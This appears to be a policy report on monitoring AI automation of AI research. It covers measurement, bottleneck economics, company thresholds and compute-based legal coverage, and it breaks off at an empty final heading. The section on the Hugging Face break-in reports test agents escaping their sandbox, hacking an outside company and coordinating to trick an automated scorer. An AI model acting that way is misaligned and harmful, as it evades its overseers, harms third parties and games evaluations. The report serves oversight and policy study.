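# Government monitoring of AI use in AI research and development

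## AI systems in AI research, and why governments want to monitor them

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making and improving AI systems, including safety research, from choosing ideas to running experiments and analysing results. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now give much of this work to their own models. AI R&D automation means any use of AI systems in this work, to any degree. It happens mostly inside a few companies, and governments learn about it mainly from what those companies choose to publish. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would mainly be responsible for finding out more. CAISI is the government's AI testing office, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

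Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations that adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model to do work is called inference. Both use computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out. A model that writes research code is doing inference, and the experiment it sets up is often a small training run. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, often before releasing it to the public and sometimes without ever releasing it.

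### What AI systems do at each stage

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with researchers from companies, government and academia. It divides AI research work roughly between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and fix bugs. The jobs overlap, and AI systems have so far been most useful in the engineering.

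People still choose most of the research ideas, though models have begun to choose some within limits that people set. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the fullest account by a developer of its own automation, describes an April 2026 project in which agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, proposed their own hypotheses about how to solve it.

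The same agents also designed every experiment in the project, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells, so the project was more a demonstration of the design stage than a usable discovery.

Anthropic gives a more ordinary example of AI helping to run experiments. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days of human work.

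Analysis often involves one model grading another's output. Toner and colleagues found that developers do this at massive scale, to filter training data and to grade solutions to problems. When Anthropic measured how often Claude's coding sessions succeed, it used a Claude model to judge them, so some of the evidence about automation is itself produced by AI.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, which the company suspects is also somewhat high. People still decide which problems matter and which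 results to trust.

Anthropic says no AI system can yet design and build its own successor unaided, but the developers expect one soon. OpenAI has announced a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites statements from leaders of both companies that predict full automation of AI R&D by 2028.

### The feedback loop

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, set out the idea behind these forecasts in 1964. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people could, and the machine it designed would be better still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow without question. The usual name for this loop today is recursive self-improvement.

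Good's scenario starts with a machine that is already smarter than any human. Toner and colleagues describe a slower start, in which AI systems take over a growing fraction of research tasks. This speeds up the research, which produces better systems that take over more of the tasks, until the whole process runs without people. Progress accelerates sharply only if there is no lasting bottleneck, and experts disagree about how strong the effect would be.

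One worry is that dangerous capabilities would arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. IFP points to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose release marked a large jump in models' cybersecurity abilities, and asks what would happen if jumps of that size came every week or every day. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme, a Mythos model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them quickly enough became the hard part of defence. Legislatures and defences against engineered viruses would face the same shortage of time.

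The other worry is that people would understand less and less about how models are made. Participants in the Georgetown workshop said that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. With more automation, the research would leave fewer human-readable records, and competition would give developers less time to read them. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it is added to the codebase. More speculatively, a model with goals its developer never intended could pass them on to models it helps build. Anthropic says the rare misbehaviour seen in current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

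More advanced AI could also bring large benefits, including faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, according to IFP. Other gains are already visible inside AI companies. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website if it had existed earlier. The April project was safety research, so a government that treated every rise in automation as a rise in danger would mistake that project for a danger.

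### What outsiders cannot see

Public tests measure what a model can do, but finding out how much of a company's research it does requires evidence from inside the company, as Anthropic itself points out. Toner and colleagues say public knowledge depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Companies' researchers often start using a new model before its release, so the models that matter most for automation may be ones that nobody outside has tested. In the workshop's most troubling scenario, AI R&D speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate in the outside world.

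US law did little to close this gap. In mid-2026, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents involving them. The event it discussed had just made the gap hard to ignore.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13.

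OpenAI (2026) first described this as an attempt to steal the test answers. In August, METR and Redwood Research, outside evaluators whom OpenAI had asked to examine part of the episode, corrected that account. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the evaluators found that the agents could already generate answers by illegitimate means. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

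Who knew and when matters most for monitoring. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. By its own account, OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received an internal alert on July 19, found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and made a public announcement on July 21. Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised its agents were responsible earlier, just after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI replied that the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

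The federal government seems to have heard about the attack first from Hugging Face, the victim. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which relays the Reuters reporting, says Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. According to a single anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026), OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its announcement. Either way, officials learned of the break-in after it was over.

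California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested this allegation. OpenAI responded that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit singles OpenAI out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

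The agents were taking a hacking test, not doing automated AI research, and nothing in the published findings shows them training a successor. The episode matters here because automated research would take place under the same conditions: an unreleased model, many agents working at once, and a developer that took about a week to find out what they had done.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures at first and later more than 1,300. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

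*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reprints the full text of an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that society might need more time, but that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

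They did not ask anyone to slow down now, propose a reporting duty, name an agency to do the work, or say how much automation would be too much. These omissions widened support for the request but left the case for it thin. IFP later reviewed the argument and found empirical support for the claim of rapid progress toward automation, but judged that the claims about serious risk and pacing as the remedy rest more on qualitative reasoning.

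Still, a government cannot control the pace of something it cannot measure. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, drew that conclusion and argued for starting with more domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the speed of progress. The statement refers to work already under way to monitor the release of frontier models, but monitoring at release comes late, because by then a model may have spent months helping to build the next one.

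### Two questions about who trains the models

In August, House members George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded to the statement by introducing the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. In his office's announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides says he wants the government to understand "who is actually training and improving these models".

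Whitesides' phrase can refer to which company is responsible, or to whether people or AI systems are doing the work inside the company. Even the company can be hard to identify. In July, Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. A government could also know which company trained a model, and in which data centre, without knowing how much of the work the company's previous model had done. That depends on who proposed an experiment, who wrote its code and whether anybody checked the result before the company relied on it. The bill is aimed mostly at this second meaning, and would let federal evaluators ask developers for estimates of the work that AI completes without human review.

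## What counts as automated AI research

Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a company whose models did nearly all of its research could truthfully report that AI completed very little work without human review, as long as its staff looked over the results. "Automation" has several meanings, and an agency could not compare figures from companies that each used a different one.

Researchers do not agree on a definition of automated AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, count any use of AI to carry out part of the research process, including safety and security research. Toner and colleagues count only uses that speed up progress in capabilities, but they include work on better chips. Researchers agree even less on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Researchers at METR (2026) found that some people use the term whenever models help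 build better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for research that runs without people. The METR researchers stopped using it as a technical term.

### Five meanings of automation

The most obvious measure is the share of research tasks that AI does. Another is the share of human labour it has replaced, which would show up in staff numbers or hours. The bill measures the share of work that no person reviews before the company relies on it. Tests of a model measure what it could do if the company allowed it. A government worried about running out of time mostly wants to know how much AI speeds up research.

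A hypothetical laboratory has 100 researchers whose work consists of ten tasks, each taking a tenth of their time before AI. The laboratory now gives nine of the tasks to a model. People still do the tenth, choosing which experiments to run, although tests show that the model could do this too. At first the staff check everything the model produces, which takes so long that the nine tasks go only twice as fast as they did before AI. The managers could then drop the checks, making the nine tasks ten times as fast as before AI, or keep the checks and dismiss half the staff.

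| | Staff check everything | Staff check nothing | Staff check everything, half dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI does | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Labour that AI has replaced | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Work that nobody reviews | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Tasks that the model could do | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Research speed compared with before AI | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 0.9 times |

An agency that asked only about tasks would find no difference between these three situations. If it asked only about jobs, it would worry most about the laboratory in the last column, where research has slowed slightly. Testing the model would not distinguish the situations either, because the model is the same in all three.

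Most existing data come from such tests. Chan and colleagues point out that the tests mainly cover software engineering, and that it is unclear how much a model with good scores speeds up work once a company has to fit it into its routines. The scores also don't set a reliable upper limit on use, because a company in a hurry may give a model work that it does badly.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

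The speeds in the table come from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when part of it runs faster. If AI does a share *p* of the work, *s* times as fast as people did, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is a share of the time that the work took before AI, and in the imagined laboratory it is 0.9. Without checks, the model's nine tasks take 0.09 of the old time and the task that people kept still takes 0.1. The whole job takes 0.19 of the old time, so research is only 5.3 times as fast, although the model does its tasks ten times as fast as people did. Even if the model did its tasks instantly, research could be at most ten times as fast, because people would still need as long to choose the experiments. If the model chose the experiments too, that limit would disappear and research would speed up by the same factor as the individual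 tasks.

The human task's share of a project's time has also grown, from 10% to 53%. An agency would therefore conclude that AI does 47% of the work if it weighted tasks by the hours they take now, and 90% if it used the old weights. Both figures are correct, so an agency would have to tell companies which weights to use.

Anthropic called its code review bottleneck a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

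The law also means that automating most of one task may speed up research only modestly. In a hypothetical case where writing code takes 40% of research time, a model that instantly wrote 80% of the code would make research as a whole about 1.5 times as fast. When AI does nearly all the tasks, the small share left has a large effect on the possible speedup. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. At exactly 99%, research could be at most 100 times as fast as without AI, and at 100% there is no limit.

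Much of the disagreement about the future concerns those last tasks. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop thought that faster progress would soon let AI overcome each remaining obstacle. Others thought that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to describe and grade, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, research speeds up but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

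Toner and colleagues doubt that data will settle this in advance, because each side can explain contrary evidence as temporary. For example, models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. One side could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other could reply that the models only needed better software tools.

### When compute is the limit

So far the arithmetic has treated research as labour alone. AI research also needs compute for experiments, and a thousand new ideas a day are of little use to a laboratory whose chips can test ten. A simple formula makes output depend on compute, *K*, and labour, *L*, together:

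output = (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)⁻¹

When labour and compute are both 1, output is 1. If compute stays at 1, ten times the labour raises output to 1.8, and a hundred times the labour raises it to 1.98. Unlimited labour cannot raise it above 2. Ten times as much of both gives ten times the output.

That ceiling depends on how well labour can stand in for compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The formula above uses an elasticity of 0.5, and any value below 1 produces a ceiling, while values above 1 do not. With an elasticity of 2 and the same equal weights, a hundred times the labour would give about 30 times the output.

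Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that software progress could drive further progress even if the stock of chips stayed the same, because better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, who then find more improvements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains the condition for acceleration as a rate of return. If doubling a company's cumulative research effort makes its software more than twice as efficient, the gain provides more than enough research capacity for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If the gain is smaller, progress slows. By Tadepalli's account, Eth and Davidson estimated that each doubling of research yields between one and four doublings of efficiency.

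This loop multiplies labour but doesn't add chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues cite Erdil and Barnett among those who think a shortage of compute could hold back the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious that shortage would be. More labour might save compute, because researchers with more time can design experiments carefully and try ideas at small scale first, but somebody eventually has to test the ideas at large scale.

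Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute allows an explosion only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers working at a constant rate would also cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

One paper estimated the elasticity of substitution between chips and staff from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It looked at how the companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. The estimate was 2.58, well above 1, when compute was measured as a raw total. It was about zero when compute was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, which means that extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

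The two estimates differ because calculations became much cheaper over the period while frontier models became much larger. The price of a frontier experiment therefore rose faster than wages. It is not obvious which measure is right, and the data for the second are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Developers know the real figures, and an agency that obtained them could improve this estimate fairly easily.

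Work published in 2026 has narrowed the question but not answered it. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and the compute needed for tasks it already does to fall fast enough. Neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the first condition and only 1.07 for the second, where 1 is the break-even point. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't resolve the argument about compute.

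The model suggests that the ceiling on speedup may be higher than Amdahl's law implies. The law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but a real laboratory might run many more cheap experiments and spend less effort choosing between them. With nine tenths of the tasks automated, Tadepalli's formula gives a ceiling of 10 times if the proportions are fixed. Under the paper's central assumption about how far one task can replace another, the ceiling is about 370 times, though reaching it would take unlimited AI labour.

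Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others, and METR's researchers summarised it in July 2026. The acceleration could fade for lack of data, compute or experiments, or because models become good at AI research without improving much at anything else. METR's researchers did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is more sceptical about the most extreme case, in which capabilities approach infinity at a definite date. For that to happen, the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without this.

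Because of the same uncertainty, an agency that knew exactly how productive a company's staff were would still not know how much faster AI was improving. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that Anthropic's staff had reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, and that the company estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take a gain about ten times larger. The post expresses strong scepticism about the company's estimate and offers a guess that progress would double once people worked about five times as fast. In the simple formula above, four times the labour gives 1.6 times the output and forty times gives 1.95, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. The post's guess implies that compute is a looser constraint than the formula assumes.

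### Which work to count

The share of work that is automated depends on which tasks are counted, and companies could count very different ones. The Decoder reports that the 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026 dealt with errors in Anthropic's API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach the model. This was skilled engineering at an AI company, but it probably did not make any model more capable, so Toner and colleagues' definition would leave it out. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts infrastructure and security engineering as part of software R&D, and might well include it. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% covers all the code merged into its codebase and does not separate research from the rest. A company could raise or lower its reported automation just by changing which tasks it counts.

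Without AI, most of the fixes would probably never have happened, because they would have taken a person so long. Work like this raises AI's share of the tasks without replacing anyone. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, is that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Other tasks disappear. Toner and colleagues report that new data scientists at Anthropic now ask Claude how the company's data pipelines fit together instead of using catalogue tools. Chan and colleagues expect people to spend more time verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, which would add human work to the list of research tasks. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when shoppers change what they buy. They can price a fixed basket of goods, which slowly goes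 out of date, or update the basket and make comparisons over time harder. An agency could keep a fixed list of tasks and ask companies to report new ones separately.

Most tasks now involve both people and AI, so a measure of automation depends on how much weight AI assistance gets. In research on the wider job market, Anthropic gives full weight to work that AI does alone and half weight to work where it assists a person. If AI did four out of ten tasks in a laboratory alone, helped with five and had no part in the last, the laboratory would be 65% automated under Anthropic's rule. It would be 90% automated if any help counted fully and 40% if only full replacement counted. Toner and colleagues deliberately don't separate the two kinds of work, because research mixes them in complicated ways. That is reasonable for a workshop report, but a company filling in a government form would need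 a rule.

Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI. No frontier developer still works without AI, and comparing the present with the past does not solve the problem because other things have changed too. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, according to figures cited by Tadepalli, who also cites an estimate that software accounts for slightly less than half of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, with more compute responsible for the rest. Progress could therefore speed up a good deal without automation. It could also stay level because AI was making up for ideas that had become harder to find.

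### Company thresholds

The largest developers have had to settle some of these questions in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as models become more capable. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has a threshold for automated R&D that the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase.

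Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled only if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the old rate. If a normal year multiplied the combined effect of compute and better algorithms by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. The company compares the new rate both with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

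OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels for automated AI research. A model reached the lower level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reached the higher level if it could act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it sped up progress for several months so that a new generation of models took a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set one level for models that had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

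A company could meet one of these definitions but not another. If AI had tripled a company's progress, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's higher level. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's. Companies can also change their definitions at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though not every revision changed this threshold.

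All three companies base their thresholds on what models could do or on how much they help or speed up research. None of the thresholds depends on how much research AI actually does or how much of it people review. The imagined laboratory could stop checking its model's work without crossing any threshold, unless the research also sped up enough.

Clymer and colleagues count AI agents as having automated most of a laboratory's internal research when the laboratory would lose more by giving up the agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. This test needs neither a list of tasks nor a rule for sharing credit. But no company would run the experiment, so its staff would have to give their best guess. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill before Congress, uses a looser definition. It would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially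 accelerate or automate" AI research, in wording that IFP quotes. An advantage of this definition is that one clear demonstration might be enough to meet it, though people could argue at length about what "materially" means.

An agency outside the company could apply only parts of these definitions. With access to a model, it could test whether the model can do particular research tasks and what that costs. To show that the model can replace a whole research staff, it would need to know everything the staff do. It could also track the progress of released models, but these may not include the most advanced ones, and it would need the company's records to link a change in pace to automation.

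METR needed Anthropic's help to review the company's February 2026 report on the risks of automated R&D. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

The share of tasks that AI does, and the share that nobody reviews, are easier to standardise. An agency could write one list of tasks, fix the weights in a base year and set a rule for mixed work. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic did something similar for its own model R&D, sorting it into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or apply the same list to another company.

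## Which developers and models would be covered

Besides defining automated research, an agency would have to decide which companies to question. The leading developers are easy to name, but a law has to describe them in general terms, and those terms determine whether it covers any other companies. Most rules start from the amount of compute a company uses to train a model. The company can estimate this before training begins, and it roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

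### Estimating training compute

The internal numbers that training adjusts are a model's parameters, and the short pieces of text that a language model trains on are tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the 10²⁶ threshold that American rules commonly use.

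Someone who knew the hardware but not the model could estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, about 28,000 H100s would need 100 days to train the example model.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. The true figure for the example model could therefore be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company this close to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have some choice about whether to report a figure above or below it.

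### The 2023 order and its successors

The US government first used the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden set reporting requirements for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly genetic sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers had to report to the government: their training activities, who held the finished model's parameters, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

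The Commerce Department proposed two regulations in 2024. The first, in January, would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The second, in September, would have required quarterly reports from developers that were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. It would also have covered owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster that size, running at half its peak speed, could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in 23 days.

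Neither regulation was final when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The quarterly reports never began. The cloud proposal was also based on a January 2021 order that remained in force, but the proposal stalled.

California's 2024 bill, *SB 1047*, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the training also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

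### The lines now in force or proposed

| | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
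| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million a year spent on training | Proposal |

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the computing-power threshold. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliated companies, have to report on the risks of using their models internally. A start-up with billions in investment but no revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and have to report much less to the state. New York has adopted the same definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

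A test based on spending would cover that start-up. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes one, but a company would have to meet the compute test as well. If an hour on an H100 costs $2, then 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $110 million, so the spending test would at first exclude few companies covered by the compute test, but it would exclude more as compute became cheaper. In May 2026 the group had suggested a broader rule for a different purpose, security reviews before release. According to CNA, that rule would have covered companies that spent $100 million a year on compute for training frontier models *or* earned $500 million a year from AI.

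The EU relies on developers to report their own models. They must estimate a model's training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as covered, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Designation lets officials deal with models that a formula would miss, but they have to know that a model exists, and companies are less certain about who will be covered. In the United States, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the director of NIST designate developers.

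New York adds a form of registration. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), large developers must file a statement every two years giving their business names and addresses and, if privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. These statements would help an agency find out who controls a developer, but the system depends on developers accepting that the law applies to them.

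The European AI Office enforces the EU rules. On August 29, 2026, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Those companies were fairly easy to find because their models were on the market. A model that never leaves the company is harder to find and may not be covered at all. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer that permanently kept a model for its own research could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission.

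### What a compute line misses

A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each uses 10²⁷ FLOP in total, more than eight times as much as the example model. Each experiment uses a hundredth of the compute set by the 10²⁶ line, so a law that applies the line to each model separately would not cover the laboratory. At $2 an hour for an H100, the experiments would cost about $1.1 billion. A spending test alone would cover the laboratory, but the double test from Americans for Responsible Innovation would not, because the laboratory has no model above the compute line. An agency interested in automated research could instead set a line for the total compute a company uses for research and training in a year.

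The Commission's guidelines exclude most exploratory experiments from the compute that developers must count. Developers can leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for research that leads to a more efficient training method. Because this exemption is worded for research run by people, it is unclear whether the exemption would still apply if an AI system designed the experiments, read the results and changed the training method itself.

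Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to estimate. During this stage, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. Suppose a model with 10¹² active parameters has trained on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens of text, which takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and leaves it below the American threshold. It then generates 2 × 10¹² tokens of attempts and trains on all of them. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so this stage adds 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. An outsider who knew only the model's size and the amount of text would wrongly conclude that it was still below.

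California and New York both count compute used for reinforcement learning, but it is unclear from their definitions whether this includes attempts the developer discards. The Commission is more specific about model-generated training data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger model. A small model could therefore stay below the compute threshold while gaining much of the ability of a model far above it. If one company trained both models, the larger one would probably bring it under the law anyway, but a company that distilled someone else's model would not be covered. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping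 Chinese companies from distilling US models without permission could add about seven months to the US lead, which suggests that those companies gain a good deal from distillation.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. IFP says the compute needed to reach a given level of ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ in two years. Automated AI research could speed up this decline, and the threshold would then become outdated fastest when an agency most needed it.

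A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. The leading developers spend so much on training that they will probably stay above any of these thresholds, but it is harder to decide whether to cover the companies just behind them.

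Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the regulator to review its compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The reviewers must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed which companies to cover among the decisions facing the state.

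### Chips, data centres and cloud customers

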